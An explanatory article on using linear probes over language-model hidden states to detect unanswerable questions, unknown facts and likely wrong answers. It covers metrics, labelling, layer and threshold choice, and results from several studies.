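# Linear probes for what language models do not know: answerability, knowledge boundaries and coming errors

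## What it means for hidden states to show that a model does not know

Many people now use language models to answer questions, but the models' wrong answers tend to read just like their right ones. Since 2022, researchers have looked for warning signs in the numbers a model computes while it processes a question. They usually use a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes those numbers as input and predicts, for instance, whether the question has an answer or whether the model's reply will be wrong.

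*FaithRL* (2026), a paper on training models to stick to the documents they are given, describes a typical failure. The question was exactly where an uprising took place. The documents covered the Haitian Revolution, but the researchers had removed the text that named the place, Saint-Domingue. A baseline model answered "Haiti" anyway. A model trained with the paper's method replied that the documents gave no specific location, and declined to answer. "Haiti" is a sensible guess, so someone who sees only the answer cannot tell that the documents don't support it.

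Just before the baseline model wrote "Haiti", its hidden states may already have differed, in a way an observer could detect, from those it computes when a passage does contain the answer. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked much the same thing in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, namely whether a model represents that a question is unanswerable even while it makes up an answer.

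### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, both models studied in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) split the word "unanswerable" into tokens starting with "un". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each token in its vocabulary, uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs again.

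The number and size of hidden states vary by model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) mainly uses Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, 2,048 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Each token position has 29 vectors, including the one that enters the first layer, for a total of roughly 59,000 numbers. Kazei reads these vectors at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the vectors at this position can reflect the entire prompt. Lavi and colleagues also read near the end of the prompt, at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply.

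A probe result concerns a particular layer and position, and the best layer depends on the label. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, Lavi and colleagues' procedure selected layer 16 as the best layer for detecting unanswerability. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei could most accurately predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer at the last layer, while the much weaker signal for correctness peaked around the middle layers.

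### What a linear probe computes

Given a hidden state h, a linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The logistic function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can serve as a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Fitting the probe means using labelled examples to choose w and b, which the next section covers. The language model's own weights do not change.

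Geometrically, the weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and a state scores higher the further it lies along that direction. States that score exactly 0 form a flat boundary. When a linear probe works, this boundary roughly separates the two groups of states, such as those for answerable and unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues compute their direction by subtracting the average hidden state of answerable examples from the average for unanswerable ones, which requires no fitting of weights. Projecting a new hidden state onto this direction gives an unanswerability score.

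A more powerful classifier would probably score higher than a linear probe, but it might solve the task itself, using whatever information about the question the hidden state carries. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason, since they are simple enough to read what a state encodes instead of learning the task. However, a linear probe misses information that a model stores nonlinearly. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical treatment, therefore concludes that a probe's success is good evidence that information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. Slobodkin and colleagues likewise treat their linear results as a lower bound.

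### Unanswerable, unknown and wrong

Papers on this subject predict three different things but often describe them in the same words, usually some version of "the model knows when it doesn't know".

Lavi and colleagues predict whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. One of their examples asks when the NBA added the three-point line, but the passage is about a soccer league that also used one. Nobody could answer the question from that passage. The label depends only on the passage and the question, so it is the same for every model.

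Whether a model knows an answer is a fact about that particular model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for a date and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, although the question has a correct answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measures knowing by sampling many answers to the same question and taking the fraction that are correct. It uses P(IK), for "I know", to mean a prediction of this fraction from the question alone, without a proposed answer. The paper also warns that a predictor of P(IK) could learn only which questions are hard in general, which would tell us little about what this particular model has learned.

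A correctness probe tries to predict whether each individual answer is wrong. For example, when asked Kazei's question about who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony, Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone other than Rod Steiger, the correct answer. The distinction from P(IK) matters most for half-known facts. If a model gets a question right in six of ten samples, its measured knowledge is 0.6, but each of the ten answers is still either right or wrong. A predictor applied to a finished answer can also use the answer itself, as Kadavath and colleagues do with P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

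Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Sufficient Context* that a model can answer a question correctly even when the documents it is given don't contain the answer. They gave models questions together with retrieved documents, and used another model to judge whether the documents held enough information. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, though a model that learned the missing fact in training can still answer correctly. An unanswerability probe should therefore flag this question, while a correctness probe should not. Another question asks whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year. A model that can't find the answer in the documents and didn't learn it in training still has an even chance of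 being right by guessing yes or no.

The strongest models in the study gave correct answers 35–62% of the time when the documents were insufficient. Some of these cases reflect mistakes by the judging model, which was 93% accurate on 115 hand-labelled examples, but Joren and colleagues attribute most of them to facts the models already knew. They also found many wrong answers when the documents contained everything needed. They conclude that a system should not abstain every time its documents fall short, because it would lose many correct answers.

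These differences affect which labels a probe builder can reuse. After switching to a new model, the builder can keep the unanswerability labels but has to work out again which questions the model knows and which of its outputs are wrong. Only the correctness labels have to be redone when the same model samples a new answer.

### Decoded, used and said

If a probe predicts one of these labels accurately on new examples, the label can be decoded from the hidden states. Two further claims often accompany this one, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the model uses the information, so that its answers would change if the information were missing. The second is that the information shows in the output text, as an expression of doubt or a refusal to answer.

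*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. This is more cautious than a once common view, recorded in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, that linear probes reveal features the network relies on because the probes are so simple. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes between information being available and being causally used, and adds that hidden states carry much more information than a model's next-token predictions reveal.

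*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how large the gap can be between the information in a model's hidden states and what the model outputs. The paper examines trials in which a model had to output one of about fifty candidate values and picked the wrong one. A linear probe was trained on the final layer in these failed trials to predict the correct value. In one setting it was right 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing. The paper calls this information "present but not used". It is fair to read the result as proof that the information was present, but it is weaker evidence about use, because a mismatch between the probe and the model's behaviour does not show where in the model the failure occurred.

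To test whether a model uses this information, researchers have to change the hidden state. Slobodkin and colleagues erase the answerability information from it and check whether the answers change, while Lavi and colleagues add their direction to it. A later section covers the results.

What a model says is easier to check than its hidden states, but it is an unreliable sign of what the model doesn't know. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, although hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%). In Kazei's data, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it failed about two thirds of them. The refusals seem to depend on a cue in the question, such as a recent year, and to have little to do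 with whether the model can answer.

A model's hidden states can also contain knowledge that is missing from its output. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model's hidden states ranked the correct answer highest while the model consistently failed to output it.

The evidence needed depends on the purpose. An engineer can block doubtful answers from outside the model using a signal that a probe can decode, even if the model does not use it, provided the probe remains accurate on real traffic. Explaining why the model answered "Haiti" requires evidence that the model used the signal.

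### AUROC, F1 and calibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the probe flags). Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 70% turn out positive.

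Accuracy alone is misleading when one label is rare. In the chain-of-thought study, 17% of the hidden states from one model belonged to the positive class, so a probe that always predicted "negative" would have been 83% accurate without detecting a single positive. Its AUROC would have been 0.5, the same as guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

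F1 has no fixed value for guessing. On a test set where half the questions are unanswerable, a classifier that flags every question gets an F1 of 0.67. F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive, so a reader needs to know which one an author picked. Slobodkin and colleagues use "unanswerable" as the positive class.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can rank questions well while its probabilities are wrong. For example, a probe might give two unanswerable questions probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, and two answerable ones 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. But half of the questions are unanswerable and the average prediction is only 0.25, so the calibration is bad. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe flags nothing and its recall is zero. Increasing the constant b in the probe's formula would raise all four probabilities without changing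 their order.

A cut-off chosen on one dataset can work poorly on another, even when the probe's direction still separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues found a direction using MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, and applied it to SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about single Wikipedia passages. With the cut-off chosen on MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's unanswerability scores gave a precision of 97.9% and a recall of 18.5%, for an F1 of 31.1%. Almost every question the method flagged was unanswerable, but it missed more than four in five of the unanswerable questions. When the researchers reset the cut-off using SQuAD examples and kept the same direction, F1 rose to 81.7%.

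Kadavath and colleagues met a similar problem with P(IK). After training on trivia questions, their predictor still separated known from unknown questions in arithmetic, coding and story completion, but its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. They fine-tuned language models with an added classifier, so this was not strictly a probe of a frozen model. Resetting a probe's cut-off is simple, but it requires labelled examples from the new dataset. Lavi and colleagues had 800 for each new dataset, while someone who deploys a probe on unfamiliar questions may have none.

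## Building the labels and fitting the probe

To build a probe that predicts whether a model will answer questions correctly, researchers usually need hundreds or thousands of questions with reference answers. They run the model on each question, save its hidden states, grade its answers and fit the probe to predict the grades from the hidden states. Choices at each step can change the probe's score.

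### Grading the answers

The most thorough way to label a question is to sample many answers to it. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 per question at temperature 1, a setting at which the model picks each token with exactly the probability it assigns to it. If 20 answers were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "known" and 10 labelled "unknown" to the training data. The usual training loss on these copies is

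−20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 2/3, so the predictor learns the share of correct answers. Thirty samples still leave some error. If the model's true success rate on a question is 50%, the measured share will typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

It takes less compute to grade a single greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing its most probable token. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues labelled tens of thousands of questions this way in *No Answer Needed* (2025). Greedy labels are repeatable, and they are the right target for a system that will answer greedily. But, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't distinguish questions the model always gets right from those where the correct answer is only slightly more probable than a wrong one.

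A builder who samples answers also has to decide what share must be correct for a question to count as "known". Kadavath and colleagues mostly used 0.5, but sometimes lowered it to 0.25 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because their model rarely solved any of those problems more than half the time. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter rule for questions about events after their models' release. They kept a question only if three models of different sizes all failed it in each of 11 attempts. This removes questions whose answers the models had somehow picked up, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it also selects for questions that models tend to fail. Format also affects the result, since the smallest model still chose the right option on about a third of the unseen questions when they were multiple choice.

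Guessing probably explains many of those correct choices, and it can also inflate labels for open questions. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model picking numbers at random would get right about three quarters of the time. Checking whether a model answers consistently can't replace grading either, because a model can repeat a wrong answer. On one of Ye and colleagues' sets of recent questions, the smallest model's most frequent answer made up 74% of its samples on average, but its accuracy was 34%.

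The grader can be a string comparison or another language model. Kadavath and colleagues compared strings, and put ten example questions and answers in the prompt so that the model would nearly always answer in the expected format. Without such control, string matching can misgrade answers. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B who won the 2009 World Series, and it replied that the St. Louis Cardinals had defeated the New York Yankees. The Yankees won that year, so a search for "New York Yankees" would mark the reply correct.

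Kazei instead had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own answers as correct, wrong or a refusal. A second model with web search regraded all 784 answers more strictly. The two graders agreed reasonably well (kappa 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but they still disagreed on a fair number of labels.

Refusals need their own category. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and found that their probe scored questions with this reply even lower than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong. Part of such a probe's AUROC may therefore come from predicting refusals, which a user will see anyway. When Kazei removed refusals from the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the lead of Llama 3.2 3B's probe over a text-only baseline fell from about 25 points to 21.

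Reference labels contain mistakes too. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of their method's errors by hand and attributed 26 to incorrect labels. For example, the dataset listed a question about where in the body the ileum is as unanswerable, even though the passage described the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. The dataset's builders had made unanswerable examples by swapping in a similar paragraph from the same article, which sometimes also contained the answer.

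If the mistakes are random, their effect on the score is easy to work out. Suppose the two classes are equally common, a fraction e of the test labels are flipped, and the probe's AUROC against the true labels is A. The measured AUROC is then

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

With 10% of the test labels flipped at random, a probe whose true AUROC is 0.90 will appear to score 0.82. Random flips in the training data do less damage to a difference-in-means probe, because on average they shorten the vector between the two class means without changing its direction. Systematic mistakes are more worrying, because if a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, a probe can learn to predict length, and its measured score may go up.

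### Choosing the token and layer

The token position determines what information the probe can use. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predict success before the model answers by probing the hidden state at the last token of the question. Kazei uses the last prompt token, which also comes before any generated text. At the first generated token, the hidden state already reflects the start of the reply, so a probe there could simply detect an opening such as "Sorry".

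A probe that judges a finished answer can read the answer's tokens. Kazei cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that information about truthfulness is concentrated at the exact answer tokens, such as a name or date, rather than in the surrounding sentence. Finding those tokens takes extra work, so some researchers average the hidden states over many tokens instead. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with the text before the final answer line. Averaging can dilute a signal that sits in one or two tokens.

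It also matters whether the model wrote the answer itself. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed models ready-made correct and incorrect answers and read the last token. Their AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models measure how well a probe judges supplied text. They leave freely generated answers to future work.

Most researchers choose the layer by fitting a probe at many depths and keeping the best one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried every second layer in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and every fourth in larger ones. AUROC was low in early layers and levelled off around the middle. Cho and colleagues found the best layer between 46% and 75% of the way through every model with at least a billion parameters, but at the last layer in the three smaller GPT-2 models.

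Several layers often score almost the same, and there is some reason to prefer the earliest of them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found that probes on middle layers tended to generalise better than probes on later ones. It proposes choosing the first layer for which

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

If the best layer reaches 0.90, this rule accepts the first layer that reaches about 0.88. A likely drawback of late layers is that their states encode a lot about the next word, because they are close to the output. Kazei's refusal probe at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B mainly tracked the word "As", because most refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff".

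To choose the layer and position, Lavi and colleagues instead compute a candidate direction at each combination of the two, add it to the model's hidden state, and keep the direction that most increases the model's probability of starting its reply with "unanswerable". This favours a direction that can change the model's output, which may not be the one that best separates the two classes.

### Fitting the direction

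Logistic regression chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average over the training examples of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

plus a penalty λ‖w‖². Here y is 1 for a known question and 0 for an unknown one, p is the probe's predicted probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many papers report a setting called C, which works inversely, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

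The penalty is needed because hidden states contain so many numbers. Kazei had 2,048 numbers per state but only 784 questions. With fewer examples than numbers, a flat boundary can almost always split the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the weights would then keep growing as the fit pushed every training probability towards 0 or 1. Builders usually standardise each hidden-state value first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty treats all values alike.

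Kazei further reduces the risk of overfitting by fitting the logistic regression to only 16 principal components, the directions along which the standardised states vary most. Principal components ignore the labels, so this step could discard a direction that varies little but predicts well. Trying several numbers of components is worthwhile, as Kazei did with values from 4 to 64. Using more directions can reduce performance. When Cho and colleagues projected GPT-2's states onto directions chosen for their covariance with the label, AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 directions to 0.62 with 32.

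The simplest estimator is the difference in means, the method behind Lavi and colleagues' direction. For known and unknown questions with average states μ₁ and μ₀, it sets w to μ₁ − μ₀, with no penalty to tune. If both classes spread out equally in every direction around their means, this is also the best linear direction. If they share a less even spread, described by a covariance matrix Σ, and are normally distributed, the best direction is

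Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot within each class, for example because the questions cover different topics. Logistic regression can learn this weighting from data, but the difference in means can't. In Kazei's refusal data, the directions from the two methods were 63° apart, and the difference in means reflected more of the questions' topic and recency. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any one probe's weights as "the" direction for a concept.

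The methods often perform similarly. Cho and colleagues found that simple rules based on distance to the class means came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe after projecting the states onto a few informative directions. Without the projection, the difference in means scored about 0.06 lower on average. Lavi and colleagues' direction was slightly worse than logistic regression on the dataset it came from (for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an average F1 of 83.7% versus 86.5%), but it generalized better to most new datasets.

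The difference in means also works with few labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match a direction fitted on 48,540. With a few hundred labels, I expect a well-penalised logistic regression and a difference in means to perform about equally well, and fitting both takes almost no compute.

A difference in means picks up everything that differs between two groups, so the choice of groups matters. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) first measured how a hidden state shifts when a correct answer follows a question, but that shift mostly reflected the presence of any answer. Contrasting correct answers with incorrect ones removed this shared part, and the new direction was better at selecting the right answer in every setup tested. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) probes a diffusion language model, a different kind of text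 generator. It subtracts each problem's average state before fitting, so that differences between problems largely cancel.

This kind of matching requires correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A probe that reads only the question has one hidden state per question, so its two groups always contain different questions, and it can learn to tell them apart by topic or difficulty. Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline checks for this.

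### Setting the threshold

A probe needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision. The usual default is a probability of 0.5 for logistic regression and the score halfway between the two class means for a difference in means. These defaults make sense if the classes are about equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Lavi and colleagues pick the threshold from validation data, labelled examples that they use neither to compute the direction nor to report the final result. For each possible threshold they find the true positive rate (TPR), another name for recall, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of answerable questions flagged by mistake. They choose the threshold that minimises

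√((1 − TPR)² + FPR²)

This is the distance from a perfect detector, which has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

In deployment the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose a wrong answer costs W and withholding a correct answer costs R. If the probability that the answer is wrong is q, answering has an expected cost of qW and abstaining has an expected cost of (1 − q)R. The system should abstain when

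q > R / (R + W)

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as withholding a correct one, the model should abstain whenever q, the predicted probability of error, exceeds 0.2. This threshold only works if the probabilities are calibrated.

### A worked example

In a toy example, a model's hidden states have two numbers each. The probe's training data contain three known questions, with states (2,1), (3,2) and (4,0), and three unknown ones, with states (0,1), (1,3) and (2,2).

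The mean of the known states is (3,1) and the mean of the unknown states is (1,2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2,−1), so a state (x,y) scores 2x − y. The point halfway between the means is (2,1.5), which scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. This score is the midpoint threshold, and the probe classifies a question as known if its state scores higher.

The known training states score 3, 4 and 8, while the unknown ones score −1, −1 and 2. The threshold classifies all six correctly, which says little, since these are the states that produced it. Four held-out states give a fairer test:

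| Held-out state | True label | Score | Decision at 2.5 | Decision at 0 |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| (1,1) | known | 1 | unknown (wrong) | known (right) |
| (3,1) | known | 5 | known (right) | known (right) |
| (0,2) | unknown | −2 | unknown (right) | unknown (right) |
| (2,1) | unknown | 3 | known (wrong) | known (wrong) |

The AUROC is the fraction of known-unknown pairs in which the known state scores higher. The known state that scores 5 is above both unknown states, while the one that scores 1 is above −2 but below 3. The known state is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy is 50% at the midpoint threshold and 75% at a threshold of 0, but the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

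The probe's one ranking error is scoring the known state (1,1) below the unknown state (2,1). No threshold can classify both correctly, so accuracy can't exceed 75% here. Fixing this would take a different direction, layer or token.

The threshold can also fail when the ranking is perfect. Replace the unknown state (2,1) with (1,2), which scores 0. Both known states now score above both unknown ones, so the AUROC is 1. But at the midpoint threshold the probe still classifies (1,1) as unknown, so its accuracy is 75%. Any threshold between 0 and 1 would classify all four states correctly.

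Lavi and colleagues' threshold failed in much this way when they moved it from MuSiQue to SQuAD 2.0. The errors reversed when they went from SQuAD 2.0 to MuSiQue, where the method identified nearly all the unanswerable questions but only 16.4% of the answerable ones. A new threshold raised the latter figure to 77.2%.

In the toy example, the threshold of 0 was chosen by looking at the test answers. Anyone building a real probe has to choose it on separate validation data, or the reported accuracy will be too high.

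### Scoring on held-out questions

A clean design uses separate data to fit the probe, choose its settings and compute the final score. Lavi and colleagues split 4,000 examples per dataset into 1,200 for computing directions, 800 for choosing the layer, position and threshold, and 2,000 for testing. With less data, researchers often use cross-validation: they divide the data into, say, five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Any standardisation or principal components should be fitted on the training parts alone.

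All answers to one question should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise a probe can match a test question to one from training and repeat its label. Cho and colleagues group their data by question for this reason. Near-duplicate questions cause the same problem. Kazei's questions came from templates, so similar ones could fall on both sides of the split. Kazei notes that this probably helped the text-only baselines at least as much as the probe, but did not run the test with similar questions grouped together.

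Reporting the layer that scores best on the test data biases the score upwards. Suppose the hidden states contain no information about the label, and the test set has 200 questions, half of them known. A probe's accuracy will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points from chance alone. The best of 29 independent probes would score about 57% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the bias is smaller in practice.

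Choosing the layer on test data inflates scores by widely varying amounts. The largest inflation comes from outside language modelling, in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the researchers had picked it on the test data.

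The figures for language models are more reassuring. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing the layer on the test data would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Cho and colleagues checked two models with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer on inner splits of the data and scores it on outer ones. The estimated bias was +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for the other, which they call negligible. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) suggests one reason the effects are so small. Its top three candidate layers scored almost the same, so the choice among them made little difference.

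I take this to mean that layer selection is unlikely to account for an AUROC of 0.90 on a large test set, but could easily produce a two-point lead over a baseline. Kazei makes the same point about small margins in that paper, where the probe's score is the peak over 29 layers. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* also reports the maximum over layers without extra held-out data, and discloses this, so readers can at least discount the result.

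Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions just for choosing which layer to probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validation within the training data, which needs no extra questions.

Rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on shuffled labels or random features can show what score chance alone could produce. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) did this with random features and found that cross-validated AUROCs varied more than its theory predicted. It therefore tests each result against a chance spread 1.4 times as wide as the theory predicted.

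### What a paper must report

A reader needs the following to interpret a probe's score:

- How many answers the researchers sampled per question, at what temperature and with what prompt, and what share of correct answers counted as "known".
- How they graded answers, how often a second grader agreed, and what they did with refusals and ambiguous questions.
- The number of examples of each class in the training, validation and test data.
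- The token position and layer, and whether the model wrote the answer or the researchers supplied it.
- How many layers and positions they tried, and which data they used to choose among them.
- The estimator, any standardisation or reduction to components, and how they set the penalty.
- Whether they kept all answers to a question, and near-duplicate questions, on the same side of each split.
- AUROC with an uncertainty interval, and for any accuracy or F1, the threshold and the data behind it. Claims about probabilities also need a calibration result.
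- The score of the same procedure on shuffled labels, and of a text-only baseline on the same test questions.

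## Detecting that a passage does not contain the answer

A model that answers questions from a supplied passage should decline to answer when the passage lacks the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues ran the first full test of whether a linear probe can detect these cases. They used three models trained to follow instructions, Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion).

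They tested each model on three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions that look plausible for their passage. Natural Questions (NQ) pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia articles, and its unanswerable questions come with the most similar other paragraph from the same article. Answering a MuSiQue question requires several paragraphs, and for unanswerable questions a similar-looking substitute replaces at least one of them. If the substitutes had been chosen at random, a probe could have succeeded just by detecting that the passage was on a different topic.

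### Probes on three older models

For each model and dataset, Slobodkin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples, using the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token as input. As a control, they fitted the same kind of probe to the embedding that enters the first layer at that position, before the model has mixed in any information from the passage or question.

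The table shows F1 scores for Flan-UL2 as percentages, with "unanswerable" as the positive class. The last row follows from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | NQ | MuSiQue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model's own abstentions, no hint | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Model's own abstentions, with a hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe on the last layer, no hint | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
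| Control probe on the embedding | 39.4 | 42.2 | 15.1 |
| Flagging every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

Without a hint, Flan-UL2 almost never declined to answer MuSiQue questions, yet the probe identified the unanswerable ones fairly well. The probe therefore can't have been detecting that the model had started to refuse. The other two models gave similar results, with probe F1 above 75% on every dataset.

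The control is rather weak, though. Its F1 is lower than that of a classifier that flags every question, and it doesn't use the words of the passage or question. It shows that the first answer token doesn't reveal the label, but a text-only baseline might still do well.

The NQ score is also weaker evidence than the scores on SQuAD and MuSiQue. Because 69% of the NQ test questions are unanswerable, flagging every question as unanswerable already gives an F1 of 81.6%, and the probe adds less than 6 points. On SQuAD and MuSiQue, the probe leads by more than 20 points.

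Slobodkin and colleagues also tested each probe on the other two datasets. The scores dropped but stayed well above the control's. They take this as a sign that the probes found something more abstract than the quirks of one dataset, but beating a control that scored so low is only modest evidence for that.

### What a hint in the prompt achieves

The hint was a single added instruction, "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'" for SQuAD and NQ, and "If there is no correct answer, reply 'N/A'" for MuSiQue. It raised abstention F1 by up to 80 points, for Flan-T5-xxl on NQ. On SQuAD, Flan-UL2 did slightly better with the hint, which requires no training or access to hidden states, than the probe did. The probe did clearly better on MuSiQue.

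The hint hardly affected the probe. The probe fitted to Flan-UL2's hidden states under the hinted prompt scored 89.9%, 87.9% and 78.3%, all within a point of the scores without the hint. The hidden states apparently contained the information either way, and the hint made the model use it.

Hints made the answers to answerable questions worse. Across models and datasets, word overlap with the reference answer fell by 8.3% on average. The drop was only 1.5 points for Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, but 16 points for OPT-IML on NQ.

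The hint's wording and any worked examples in the prompt also affect performance. On a SQuAD development set, Flan-T5-xxl scored 89.4% for overall answer quality when told to reply "unanswerable", but 67.2% when told to reply "IDK" if it didn't know. Adding two worked examples to the hinted prompt lowered OPT-IML's abstention F1 on MuSiQue from 54.1% to 27.5%. Choosing a hinted prompt therefore requires labelled examples, much as training a probe does.

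Slobodkin and colleagues also looked for abstentions among the candidate answers a model generated but did not output. Beam search builds several likely answers in parallel and normally returns the most probable one. In their relaxed version, the system replies "unanswerable" if any of the final candidates is an abstention, such as "N/A" or "I don't know". With three candidates, this raised Flan-UL2's abstention F1 on SQuAD from 50.1% to 65.4%. Scores on answerable questions fell by about 2 points on SQuAD and by at most 9 points across all the settings tested. An abstention often ranked just below the made-up answer, although less often than one would expect from the probe's 90.4%.

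### A direction chosen by its effect on the output

Lavi and colleagues tested two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They kept the same three datasets and added RepLiQA. Its documents were written by people for the dataset and do not appear on the web, so a model can't answer from memory.

They choose among candidate directions by adding each one to the hidden state and recording p, the probability that the reply then starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". Each candidate's score is the average over the validation questions of

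log p − log(1 − p)

This is the log-odds of starting with "un". It is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. As in Llama, the best candidate in Gemma came from near the middle of the model, at layer 26 or 27 of 48.

Lavi and colleagues tested each direction on new questions from the dataset it came from. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, ranged from 75.9% (Gemma on MuSiQue) to 96.4% (Llama on RepLiQA). Random guessing on these balanced test sets would give about 50%.

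A prompt that invited abstention sometimes matched or beat the direction. With Gemma, the prompt scored 80.8% on NQ and 79.2% on MuSiQue, while the direction scored 80.6% and 75.9%. The direction did much better on RepLiQA, where it scored 89.0% and the prompt 62.3%.

### How well the direction transfers

Lavi and colleagues also tested each direction on the three datasets it did not come from, and did the same with a logistic regression classifier. Recall on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 7.4 points for the directions and 30.2 points for the classifiers.

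The direction transfers better than the classifier, but recall alone exaggerates its advantage, because a method can keep its recall high by flagging too many examples as unanswerable, as Llama's SQuAD direction did on MuSiQue. Macro F1, which penalises such false alarms, fell by about 12 points for the direction and 20 for the classifier, averaged over both models and all pairs of different datasets.

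The exception is MuSiQue, where the classifier beat the direction by 8.4 to 12.2 points of macro F1 when both came from other datasets. The direction did poorly there mostly because of its threshold. Resetting the threshold on labelled MuSiQue examples raised the macro F1 of Llama's SQuAD direction from 48.6% to 77.0%, about the same as that of a direction computed on MuSiQue itself. Across all the datasets, directions from other datasets with a reset threshold came, on average, within 2.6 points of directions computed on the target dataset.

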